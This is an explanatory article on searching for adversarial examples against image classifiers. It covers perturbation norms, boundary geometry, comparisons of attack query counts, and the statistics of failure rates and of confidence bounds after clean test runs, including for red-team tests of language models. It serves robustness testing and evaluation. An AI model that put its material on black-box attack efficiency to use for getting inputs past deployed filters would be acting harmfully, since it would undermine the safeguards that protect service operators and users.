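# How to sample for adversarial examples in high-dimensional input spaces

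## What is being searched for, and what counts as a trial?

An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong, even though it lies within a stated distance of an input the model gets right. The standard case is an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "deer" or "ship". A well-chosen change to the picture, too small for a person to notice, can make the label wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the values of a photograph by 0.007 each, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the network GoogLeNet changed its classification. Attackers look for such inputs to get past a filter, while engineers want to learn how a system breaks and sometimes train it on the inputs they find. The search is hard because even a small image has thousands of values to change, most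 small changes have no effect on the label, and testing each change requires running the model.

### Images, distances and boundaries

A computer stores a colour image as three brightness values per pixel. These values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and written in a row, form a vector of d numbers, where d is the input dimension. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. Each image is a point in d-dimensional space, and a perturbation is a vector δ added to it.

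The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest single entry, ignoring sign. For δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0), the l2 norm is 0.05 and the l-infinity norm is 0.04. In many dimensions the two can differ much more. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a common limit in experiments, gives an l-infinity norm of 0.031 and an l2 norm of 1.74. Shifting only one value by 0.5 makes both norms 0.5. This second perturbation is about sixteen times as large as the first in the l-infinity norm, but less than a third as large in the l2 norm. A budget R, the largest perturbation the search may use, is therefore meaningful only if the norm is stated. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes both norm and radius part of the specification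 of robustness.

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. The search needs a single number that measures how close the model is to failing. A convenient choice is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, called the loss here. If the correct class is "deer" with a score of 2.1, and the next highest is "horse" with 1.4, the loss is −0.7. The model fails once the loss rises above zero, so the search maximises the loss, though many papers flip the sign and minimise. The gradient of the loss is a vector of d numbers, one for each input value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. It points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all d numbers in one backward pass through the network.

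The loss is zero where the two highest scores tie. These points form the decision boundary, a surface of d − 1 dimensions. The boundary distance r is the Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest point on this surface. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) note in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* that the shortest perturbation to the boundary is perpendicular to it, as is the gradient at the point where they meet.

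### A linear example

A linear classifier with two classes has all of these parts in their simplest form, and it makes the costs of different searches easy to compare. Its loss is L(x) = w·x + b, where w is a fixed vector of d weights, b is a constant, and w·x means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Scale w to length 1 and take a correctly classified image x₀ whose loss is −r. The gradient is then w at every point, the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, and a perturbation δ changes the loss to

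L(x₀ + δ) = −r + w·δ.

The shortest path across the decision boundary is a step of length r along w. This is a special case of the closed-form formula that *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives for any linear classifier. A step of exactly r only reaches the boundary, where the classes tie, so a search has to go slightly further. On deep networks, *DeepFool* overshoots by 2 per cent.

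Suppose d = 3,072, the l2 budget is R = 2r, and pixel values need not stay between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ succeeds when w·δ exceeds r. If δ uses the whole budget, w·δ equals 2r times the alignment, the cosine of the angle between δ and the gradient. So δ succeeds exactly when the alignment is above one half, meaning that δ is within 60 degrees of the gradient. In 3,072 dimensions, almost no random direction is that close.

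The example also shows why imperceptible changes can be enough. Suppose r = 1 and all the weights have the same magnitude, 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. Moving each input value by 0.018 (less than five of the 255 brightness steps) in the right direction reaches the boundary. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued more generally that when the change to each entry has a fixed limit, the change in a linear model's output can grow in proportion to the number of entries, because many tiny contributions add up.

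The half-space model approximates the failures near an input as filling one side of a flat boundary. Real networks resemble this only locally, and measurements partly support the approximation. Fawzi and colleagues computed the curvature of the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small networks and found it close to zero in the large majority of directions and large in a few. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found curvature of both signs at every boundary point they examined, and flatter boundaries in networks trained on adversarial examples.

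They also looked for many mutually perpendicular directions that each reach the boundary, and the distance grew only slowly over the first fifty. This could not happen with a single flat boundary, because once a search has used the direction w, no direction perpendicular to it crosses the boundary. Curvature explains some of the difference, and the number of classes presumably does too, since a ten-class network can have several boundaries near one image. Pixel limits also matter. For the ordinary network, Paiton and colleagues could guarantee only that at least 40 per cent of their sampled directions met the boundary at a legal image. The linear example is useful for seeing how search effort scales, but less so for predicting the count on a particular network.

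### Three different goals

In much of the literature, the goal is to find any failure within a fixed budget. In the linear example, a perturbation of length 1.9r then counts as much as one of length 1.01r, and the search can stop at its first success. The sampler should make every perturbation as long as the budget allows, since shorter ones make failures harder to find.

Other searches look for the smallest perturbation that causes a failure, which in the linear example means finding r itself. After the first success, the search continues for a smaller perturbation. The perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for GoogLeNet averaged 0.19 per cent of the length of the image vector. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, calls the two families FixedBudget and MinNorm. It converts a FixedBudget attack into a MinNorm one by running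 it at a series of budgets and keeping the smallest budget that works.

A safety engineer may care more about how often a network fails than whether it can fail at all. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the example of a network that classifies objects in front of an autonomous vehicle. No such network will be perfect, so the useful quantity is the failure rate p, the probability that the network fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution. The straightforward way to estimate p is to draw inputs independently from that distribution and report the fraction on which the network fails. A trial is one such draw, checked for failure.

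This p depends on both the model and the distribution of perturbations. In the linear example, p is exactly zero for perturbations of length 0.9r and positive, though minute, for perturbations of length 2r. The distance to the boundary does not determine p either. Suppose a second classifier's failures near x₀ form a thin spike with its tip at distance r. Both classifiers have the same smallest perturbation, but random draws hit the spike far less often than the half-space. Webb and colleagues criticize minimum distortion as a metric for the same reason, because it conveys little about how common adversarial examples are. Conversely, a method that steers straight to a failure gives no estimate of p unless it corrects for the steering. Failure to find an adversarial example, by any search method, does not show that none exists.

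Each goal has a harder, targeted form that requires the model to give one particular wrong label rather than any wrong label. Query counts for targeted and untargeted searches should be reported separately.

### What the search can see

In a white-box setting, the searcher has the model's internals and can compute gradients. For the linear classifier, the searcher can read w directly and find an adversarial perturbation in one step. In a score-based setting, each query (one evaluation of the model on one input) returns the output scores. The searcher learns −r + w·δ for each δ tried, and so can tell whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. In a label-only setting, each query returns only the predicted class, so the searcher can't distinguish a perturbation that almost changed the label from one that pointed in the wrong direction.

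Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely classes, which gives an attacker more than a label but less than the full set of scores. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) treat this as a separate case in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot see. They adapted a strong score-based method to this case, but it mostly did worse than a method that used labels alone, so extra information helps only as far as the search can use it. The scores may also be misleading. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe a defence that keeps the predicted label but alters the returned probabilities so that a gradient estimated from them points the wrong way.

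Random sampling draws independently from a fixed distribution, so each draw is a trial in the sense above, and with a failure rate of p the first failure takes about 1/p draws on average. Random search proposes a random change to the current input, keeps it if the loss improves, and repeats. Its queries are not trials, because each depends on earlier results, and no single p describes them. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) includes a footnote to prevent confusion between the two terms. Its own method is a random search that changes square patches of an image.

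### How to read a published query count

Most papers report the average number of queries an attack needed, and most average over successful runs only, stopping each run at a limit such as 10,000 queries. An attack that succeeds only on easy images can then appear to need few queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared their method with SimBA-DCT, which tries one direction at a time from a fixed set. The comparison used the ImageNet network Inception v3, with a limit on the l2 norm of the perturbation.

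| Measure | SimBA-DCT | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the attack failed | 35.5% | 7.1% |
| Mean queries, own successes only | 651 | 1,100 |
| Mean queries, each failure charged at 10,000 | about 3,970 | about 1,730 |
| Mean queries, images that all three attacks in the comparison fooled | 647 | 352 |

On the images that SimBA-DCT, the Square Attack and a third attack all fooled, SimBA-DCT needed nearly twice as many queries as the Square Attack. SimBA-DCT seems to need far fewer when each attack is averaged over its own successes, because the Square Attack's average then includes hard images on which SimBA-DCT failed.

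The row that counts each failure as using the full query limit is calculated from the two rows above it, following a convention in the supplement to *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020). If an attack succeeds on fewer than half the images, its median in this row is 10,000, however few queries its successes took. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) instead compares methods on the images where the weakest baseline succeeded, which is fairer but excludes the hard images.

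The mean number of queries can also be much higher than the median, because a few difficult images can take thousands of queries each. Against the network ResNet-50, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05, the Square Attack needed a mean of 73 queries and a median of 11. Against VGG-16-BN, another network, the mean was 31 and the median was 1, so in at least half of the successful attacks, the striped pattern the search starts from was enough. The mean is the better guide to how many queries a test of many images will need in total.

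The query count needs to be reported with the perturbation size. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced SimBA, recommends reporting success rate, number of queries and perturbation norm together. Label-only methods often start from an image the model already misclassifies and then move it closer to the original. They have a "success" from the outset, so the informative figure is the remaining distance to the original. *BlackboxBench* (2023) therefore plots success rate against queries for score-based attacks, and remaining distance against queries for label-only ones.

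The amount of computing per query also varies. Cinà and colleagues count both forward and backward passes, so their limit of 2,000 allows 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Restarts and internal tuning count towards the same limit. One software library ran the gradient attack APGD with five random starts where the original code used one, and under the shared limit its score for finding near-smallest l1 perturbations (l1 being the sum of the absolute changes) fell from 90.9 to about 26 per cent. The time per pass varies too. In the l2 tests on CIFAR-10, APGD made about 1,530 passes in 709 seconds, while a method called DDN made 1,996 in 278. Counts of queries to a target also leave out the searcher's own computation, such as training a surrogate model to suggest directions. Suya and colleagues argue for comparing attacks by time for this reason. But when a remote service charges for each query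 or limits the query rate, the query count may still determine whether an attack is practical.

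## How many random trials does a failure rate imply?

Random sampling is the simplest search for a failure, and the average number of trials it needs depends only on the failure rate p. Because the draws are independent, each one has probability p of producing a failure, regardless of earlier results. If a classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, each trial takes one query.

### Waiting for the first failure

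The first failure comes on trial k if the model handles the first k − 1 draws correctly and gets the next one wrong. This has probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹p, so k follows a geometric distribution. Its mean, m, satisfies m = 1 + (1 − p)m, because the search always uses one trial and, with probability 1 − p, is then back where it started. Solving for m gives m = 1/p.

A tester who budgets for the average will often come away with nothing. The probability that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, so seeing at least one failure with confidence c takes

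n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

trials, rounded up. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/p trials. For 99 per cent the figure is about 4.6/p.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested simulated humanoids trained to stand without falling. A typical one fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, random testing needs 110,000 episodes on average to find a fall, and about 330,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Training took roughly 275,000 episodes, and a random test of that length would find no falls about 8 per cent of the time.

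The waiting time also varies a great deal. Half of all searches end within 0.69/p trials, or 76,000 episodes here, but 37 per cent are still running after 1/p trials and 13.5 per cent after 2/p. (Uesato and colleagues give this last figure as above 50 per cent in an appendix, but the limit they state there is e⁻², or 13.5 per cent.) Earlier clean episodes don't shorten the expected wait, so after 110,000 of them the average remaining wait is still 110,000.

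### What a clean run shows

Now suppose that n trials have produced no failure. A high failure rate would make such a run unlikely, so the tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every p for which a clean run of n trials has a probability below 5 per cent. The largest p left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same limit for patients in small medical trials:

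p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The approximation is slightly conservative. After 10 clean trials it gives a limit of 30 per cent, while the exact limit is 26 per cent. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials as enough to bound p below 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001. The 95 per cent confidence level means that if p were above the limit, fewer than one run of trials in twenty would have no failures. It is not the probability that this model's failure rate is below the limit, because that also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

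A run with no failures may be consistent with a wide range of failure rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known set for provoking harmful answers from language models. If none of the 520 produces a harmful answer, the harm rate is below 0.57 per cent, or one in 174, with 95 per cent confidence. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would pass this test 59 per cent of the time. A pass is 0.77 times as likely at that rate as at one in 2,000, so it gives little reason to prefer the lower rate. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,600 clean trials to bring that ratio down to one to ten.

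Very low failure rates require an impractical number of trials. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car maker that can accept at most one crash in 100 million miles, and would have to drive at least that far to gain reasonable confidence that it meets this limit. By the 3/n rule, 95 per cent confidence would require 300 million miles without a crash. A run without failures also cannot show that p is above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard exact confidence interval then has a lower bound of zero.

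The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends first checking how thorough the detection methods were, then using 3/n for samples above 30. If a check catches only half of all failures, n clean results bound the true rate at about 6/n.

More seriously, the bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. Kaur gives an extreme case in which all the harm lies in a region that test inputs almost never reach but real inputs almost always do. No number of clean trials can bound the failure rate in real use unless the tester knows something about how the two distributions are related.

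A searcher who picks inputs is an even harder case. In the linear example, random perturbations would produce no failures in any practical number of trials, so the tester could correctly report a bound of 3/n on the failure rate. Despite that bound, a searcher who can read the weight vector w needs only one query to find a failure.

The stopping rule also matters. Checking the results after every trial does no harm if the first failure ends the test. But if the tester restarts the count after each failure and stops at the first run of 2,995 clean trials, a system with a constant p = 0.001 will produce such a run after about 19,000 trials on average, and the tester will wrongly report that p is below 0.001. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) covers a related case, in which developers keep testing after a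 failure and want to know how likely the next output is to fail in a new way. Its upper bound holds at all times simultaneously, so a developer can check it repeatedly and stop whenever it is low enough. The method also extends to test tasks whose distribution differs from the one expected in use, provided the shift is known.

### Measuring the rate

Measuring p takes far more trials than finding one failure. The plain Monte Carlo estimate is the fraction of n independent trials that fail. Score each trial 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), and averaging n scores divides the variance by n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate as a fraction of the true rate:

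√((1 − p)/(np)).

Here np is the expected number of failures. When p is small, the relative error is about one over the square root of np, so an error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. At p = 10⁻⁶, that takes about 10⁸ trials.

| Failure rate p | Average trials to first failure | Trials for a 95% chance of a failure | Trials for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
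| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 1/110,000 | 110,000 | about 330,000 | about 11 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | about 3 million | about 100 million |

With the number of trials in the last column, one standard deviation of the estimate is 10 per cent of the failure rate. A 95 per cent confidence interval that extends only 10 per cent either side of the estimate requires 1.96² times as many trials, or about 380 million at p = 10⁻⁶, by the formula in Rubino and Tuffin's *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation* (2009).

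With far fewer than 1/p trials, the estimate is usually zero. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation, then shrinks to the single point zero, as Rubino and Tuffin warn. This suggests perfect precision when the test has measured almost nothing, so the 3/n bound is the one to report. If a failure does turn up early, the estimate is much too high. One failure in 1,000 trials gives 0.001, a thousand times the true rate if p is 10⁻⁶. The estimates average out to p only because these rare overestimates balance the many zeros.

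None of these formulas includes the input dimension d, which is the main advantage of random sampling over methods that evaluate a function on a regular grid. Rubino and Tuffin show that the error of one such method, the trapezoidal rule, is proportional to n^(−2/d). For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, halving that error would take 2¹⁵³⁶ times as many evaluations, while halving the error of a random sample takes four times as many trials in any dimension. A high dimension can still make random sampling impractical, but only by making p small.

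### Inputs that fail at different rates

The calculations so far use the same p for every image, but some images fail more easily than others. In the linear example, an image close to the boundary fails under many more random perturbations than one further away. Suppose each trial applies a random perturbation to an image and checks the label, and half the images in a collection have a failure rate of 0.1 while the other half have a rate of 10⁻⁴.

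A tester who picks a new image at random for every trial sees a failure with probability (0.1 + 0.0001)/2, or about 0.05, so the first failure takes about 20 trials on average. A tester who picks one image at random and reuses it for every trial needs 10 trials on average if the image is easy and 10,000 if it is hard. The overall average is (10 + 10,000)/2, or about 5,000 trials, even though each trial, taken by itself, still has a 5 per cent chance of failure.

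The difference arises because each clean result makes it less likely that the image is an easy one. After 20 clean trials on the same image, that chance has dropped from 50 per cent to 11 per cent. Further trials on it are mostly wasted, whereas a fresh image still has a 50 per cent chance of being easy. For 95 per cent confidence of seeing a failure, the first tester needs 59 trials and the second about 23,000. An image whose boundary lies beyond the budget has a failure rate of zero, and a search that stays with it never ends. If any such images exist, the average number of trials over all images is infinite.

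Fresh images are the right choice for testing whether the model fails anywhere in the collection, but testing whether one particular image can be attacked requires repeated attempts on that image. Most published attacks target individual images in this way, which is one reason a few hard images can dominate their average query counts. When there are many different failure rates, spread out towards zero, the chance of having seen no failure may fall as a power of the number of attempts, far more slowly than the exponential decline for a single rate.

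A tester who can tell which images are likely to fail needs fewer trials. Uesato and colleagues point out that if each input's failure rate is known, the quickest search on average is to try the input with the highest rate repeatedly. No other trial has a better chance of finding a failure. In the example, this reduces the average from 20 trials to 10, a modest gain because failures were already easy to find on half the images.

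The gain is much larger when the weak inputs are rare. Suppose that one image in 10,000 has a failure rate of 0.1 and the rest never fail. Uniform sampling then has p = 10⁻⁵ and needs 100,000 trials on average. If a fast test lets the sampler choose a weak image one time in ten, a trial fails with probability 0.01 and the average drops to 100, even though nine in ten choices are still wrong.

The fraction of failures in such a sample no longer estimates p, because the sampler has changed the distribution. The tester corrects for this by weighting each failure by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. Here the sampler picks each weak image 1,000 times too often, so each failure counts as one thousandth, and a failure fraction of 0.01 gives an estimate of 10⁻⁵. Reaching 10 per cent relative error takes about 9,900 trials instead of 10 million.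 The correction works only if the sampler can reach every input that might fail, because weighting cannot account for failures that are never sampled.

### Draws that depend on each other

Repeated trials on one image are correlated because they share that image's unknown failure rate, so they tend to pass or fail together. Here, the true failure rate for the whole collection is 5 per cent. A hundred trials on one randomly chosen image show no failures about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for a hundred trials on fresh images. Applying the 3/n rule to a hundred failure-free trials on one image would give an upper limit of about 3 per cent for the whole collection, which is below the true rate.

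Survey statisticians handle such clusters by working out how many independent draws the sample is worth:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of draws in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two draws from the same cluster. In the example ρ is about 0.05, so a hundred trials on one image are worth about 16 independent ones. Kaur applies the formula to prompts written from a shared template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153. As Kaur cautions, putting the reduced number into the earlier formulas gives only a rough answer. Sixteen independent trials would miss every failure 44 per cent of the time, compared with the exact 50 per cent for the hundred trials on one image.

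Samplers that make each new draw by altering the last one also produce correlated draws. Webb and colleagues move their samples by random steps and note that taking more steps weakens the correlation but requires more model evaluations.

Correlation between draws can also help, if a failure on one draw makes a failure on another less likely. Rubino and Tuffin describe a method that does this by drawing samples in opposing pairs. In the linear example, the pair would be δ and −δ, which can't both cross the boundary, so the variance of the estimate falls from p(1 − p)/n to p(1 − 2p)/n. When p is one in a million, that saves about one trial in a million, so the method is almost useless for rare failures.

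Attempts don't count as separate trials when a searcher bases each one on the results of earlier ones. In Kaur's example, an expert who tries a hundred prompts this way has run only one trial. The whole campaign can count as a trial if each repetition uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the others. If ten such campaigns all find nothing, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26 per cent on the chance that another campaign of the same kind succeeds.

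## Why do random directions rarely work in high dimensions?

In the linear example, a perturbation of length 2r succeeds only if it points within 60 degrees of the gradient. The probability p that a random direction succeeds is therefore the fraction of all directions within that angle. This fraction is a third in two dimensions, a quarter in three, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴ in 3,072.

### The angle to the gradient

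A program can sample a uniformly random direction by drawing d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and dividing them by the length of the vector they form. This procedure favours no direction, so we can rotate the axes until the first one points along the gradient w without changing the distribution. The alignment with w is then the first entry of the random unit vector. The squares of the d entries add up to 1, and every entry has the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The typical (root mean square) alignment is therefore 1/√d, whatever the gradient is.

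The cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient has a typical size of 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.0026 for a 224 by 224 colour image. About two thirds of random directions in the CIFAR-10 space are within one degree of being perpendicular to the gradient. Half of all directions point towards the boundary rather than away from it, but nearly all of these make very little progress towards it.

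Random directions are also nearly perpendicular to one another. *Mind the Gap*, a paper on detecting attacks from their queries, shows that two vectors with d entries, each randomly +1 or −1, have an alignment larger in size than √(2 ln d/d) with probability at most 2/d. At d = 3,072, fewer than one pair in 1,500 has an alignment above 0.072.

This regularity can reveal an attack. Suppose an attack makes three consecutive queries to the same image, using independent perturbations of equal length. The steps from the first query to the second and from the second to the third will form an angle very close to 120 degrees. The label-only attack HopSkipJump produces this pattern, and the detector in *Mind the Gap* caught it from as few as 16 queries.

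### The failure rate as a slice of a sphere

All perturbations of length R form a sphere around the image. Under the half-space model, a flat boundary at distance r cuts off a cap of this sphere, and p is the fraction of the sphere's surface that the cap covers. The cap contains the perturbations with alignment above r/R.

To find its area, cut the sphere into thin bands of constant alignment a. Each band runs around a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − a²), in units of R, whose surface has d − 2 dimensions. The area of the band is proportional to that radius to the power d − 2, multiplied by the band's width, da/√(1 − a²). The probability density of the alignment is therefore proportional to

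(1 − a²)^((d−3)/2),

and p is the integral of this expression from r/R to 1, divided by its integral from −1 to 1. Statistical software can compute it as

p = ½ I((d − 1)/2, ½) evaluated at 1 − (r/R)²,

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function.

With d = 3,072 and R = 2r, the formula gives p = 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴. This can be roughly checked by hand because one factor, (1 − ¼) to the power (d − 1)/2, accounts for almost all of what makes p so small. That factor is 0.75 to the power 1,535.5, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹², and the remaining factors multiply it by about 1/70.

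A simpler formula works for larger perturbations. In high dimensions the alignment is close to normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, so

p ≈ Φ(−√d·r/R),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The approximation replaces ln(1 − a²) with −a² and drops the later terms, the first of which is −a⁴/2. As a result it overstates p by a factor of roughly exp(d(r/R)⁴/4), and by more when r/R is large. It is reliable when R/r is well above (d/4)^(1/4), which is 5.3 for CIFAR-10.

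| Length R | Alignment needed | Exact p | Normal approximation | Average trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2r | 0.5 (60.0°) | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁹³ |
| 5r | 0.2 (78.5°) | 2.1 × 10⁻²⁹ | 7.4 × 10⁻²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 10r | 0.1 (84.3°) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 72 million |
| 23.8r | 0.042 (87.6°) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 55.4r | 0.018 (89.0°) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 6 |

At R = 2r, the approximation is too large by a factor of 10²⁵, but the search is hopeless whether we use the approximate or the exact value. At R = 10r, the error is only about 7 per cent.

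Solving the approximation for R gives the perturbation length needed for a chosen failure rate p. One per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so p = 0.01 requires R = √d·r/2.33, or about 24r. Increasing the length further has limited value, because half of the sphere faces away from the boundary and p can therefore never exceed one half.

In tests by Paiton and colleagues on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, perturbations of length 0.1 in a well-chosen direction changed nearly half of the correct predictions. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, a perturbation of that length changes each value by less than half of one brightness step out of 255. If r is 0.1, random perturbations must have length 2.4, or about 11 brightness steps per value, to cause failures 1 per cent of the time.

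### How far a random direction has to go

A search could instead fix one random direction and follow it forwards and backwards until the label changes. If the boundary is flat, the search crosses it at a distance of r divided by the size of the alignment, typically about √d·r. In the linear example, the median distance is 82r, and 90 per cent of directions cross between 28r and 880r. The average distance is infinite because a few directions run almost parallel to the boundary.

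Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the √d rule holds for any classifier whose decision boundary is close enough to flat. Their bounds are loose for a single random direction. With one flat boundary and d = 3,072, the theorem guarantees with at least 90 per cent probability that the distance to the boundary along that direction is between 17r and 1,800r.

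The curvature condition is strict because a step in a random direction has to be long, about L = √d·r. Over a distance L, a surface of curvature κ departs from a flat one by about κL²/2, which here is κdr²/2. This has to be small compared with r, so κ must be well below 2/(dr). The theorem requires κ to be at most 0.2/(dr), and lower still to allow for unlucky directions. It defines κ as 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, taken at the point where that ball is smallest. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072, so R would have to be at least 15,000r.

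Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition, since their boundaries bend sharply in a few directions. The √d rule can still hold because a random perturbation spreads its length about equally over all directions. The error from treating the boundary as flat then depends on the average curvature, and a few sharp bends add little to that average when thousands of other directions are nearly flat. Consistent with this, Paiton and colleagues found much less curvature within randomly chosen subspaces than within subspaces built from adversarial directions.

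Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four networks, including the ImageNet network VGG-19. They searched for the shortest perturbation within random subspaces instead of along single lines. For a subspace with m dimensions, the predicted distance is √(d/m)·r. For m as small as a hundredth of d, the measured distances were on average within 10 per cent of the prediction. In two-dimensional slices through the input space, the boundaries looked almost flat except at corners where the regions of different classes met.

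### Other kinds of noise

Random changes to an image often have a limit on each value rather than on the total length. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the √d rule to such cases in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. The lp norms are a family that includes the l2 and l-infinity norms. Writing q for the index, to keep p for the failure rate, they drew noise uniformly from all perturbations up to a given size in the lq norm. They then asked how large this size must be for a fixed small fraction of draws to fail. For a linear classifier, it exceeds the smallest adversarial perturbation in the same norm by a factor of order

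d^(1/q) · ‖w‖_q′ / ‖w‖₂, where 1/q + 1/q′ = 1.

For l2 noise, this factor is √d. In other norms, it depends on how the classifier spreads its weight over the input values. When w points in a random direction, the factor is still of order √d for every norm except l1, where it grows as √(2d ln d).

The linear example with r = 1 and equal weights shows the l-infinity case. A well-chosen perturbation needed only 0.018 per value. If each change is instead drawn uniformly between −s and s, the total effect w·δ has a standard deviation of s/√3, so a 1 per cent failure rate needs s = 0.74. That is 190 brightness steps instead of fewer than five. (With changes of exactly +s or −s, the figure falls to 110 steps, since each perturbation then uses its whole budget.)

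If the classifier used only one input value, choosing the direction would give almost no advantage, because random noise about 2 per cent larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation would cause a misclassification 1 per cent of the time.

Franceschi and colleagues fitted the one free constant in their estimate on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. With the same constant, the estimate closely predicted the noise needed to change VGG-19's label on 200 ImageNet images, for every norm they tried. They also tested the estimate on rounding errors, which behave much like uniform noise. It predicted that most images could be reduced to eight brightness levels without changing the label, and tests on 8,000 images broadly agreed.

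The formula was less accurate when the noise depended on the content of the image. In a test on 30,000 images, Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to nearly white pixels. On images with large white areas, the network tolerated more noise than the formula predicted. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so noise on them is not aligned with the gradient in the typical way. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) treats input-dependent noise as a separate case in its definition of robustness. The 1/√d alignment comes from sampling all directions with equal probability, so a search that uses a different distribution can do better or worse.

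### Do real networks behave like half-spaces?

Random sampling offers a direct test of the half-space model. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. In the linear example w·δ is then normal with standard deviation σ, so the failure rate μ is Φ(−r/σ). Solving for r gives

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

which does not contain d at all. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a linear model that fails on 1 per cent of noisy images at σ = 0.1. It must have a failure at distance 0.23.

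The length of the noise is close to σ√d, so it grows with the dimension d. In three dimensions, a typical noise vector has length 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the failure. In 3,072 dimensions, it has length 5.54, about 24 times that distance. This matches the ratio in the table because the length varies by only about 1 per cent, so the draws lie almost on a sphere.

To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found, for each test image, the noise level σ at which a network misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest failure with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard gradient-based method. The half-space model predicts that this failure lies at a distance of 2.33σ. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained ordinarily and some on noisy images, plus a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. Most results were close to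 the prediction.

There are two reasons for caution about this agreement. First, PGD finds a nearby failure but not necessarily the nearest, so it gives only an upper limit on r, and the search stopped at a distance of 1. Second, the plotted points were medians over groups of 50 images, and single images can differ more. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the rate at which noise changed the label to "miniature poodle" implied a failure at distance 0.246. PGD found one with that label fairly close to the prediction, at 0.189. But when any wrong label counted, it found "indri" at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

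The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the line, with its nearest known failures further away than its failure rate in noise implied. This can be consistent with the flatter boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured in such networks, because they measured curvature on the boundary near the image. The noise in Ford's test lands more than twenty times further out, where the boundary can be quite different. PGD may also have missed closer failures.

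Adversarial training made one network for handwritten digits resistant to small l-infinity perturbations, apparently by teaching it to round pixel values towards black or white. Yet in noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for an ordinarily trained network. Adversarial training had moved the nearest failures further away but made random failures more common, which is impossible with a flat boundary.

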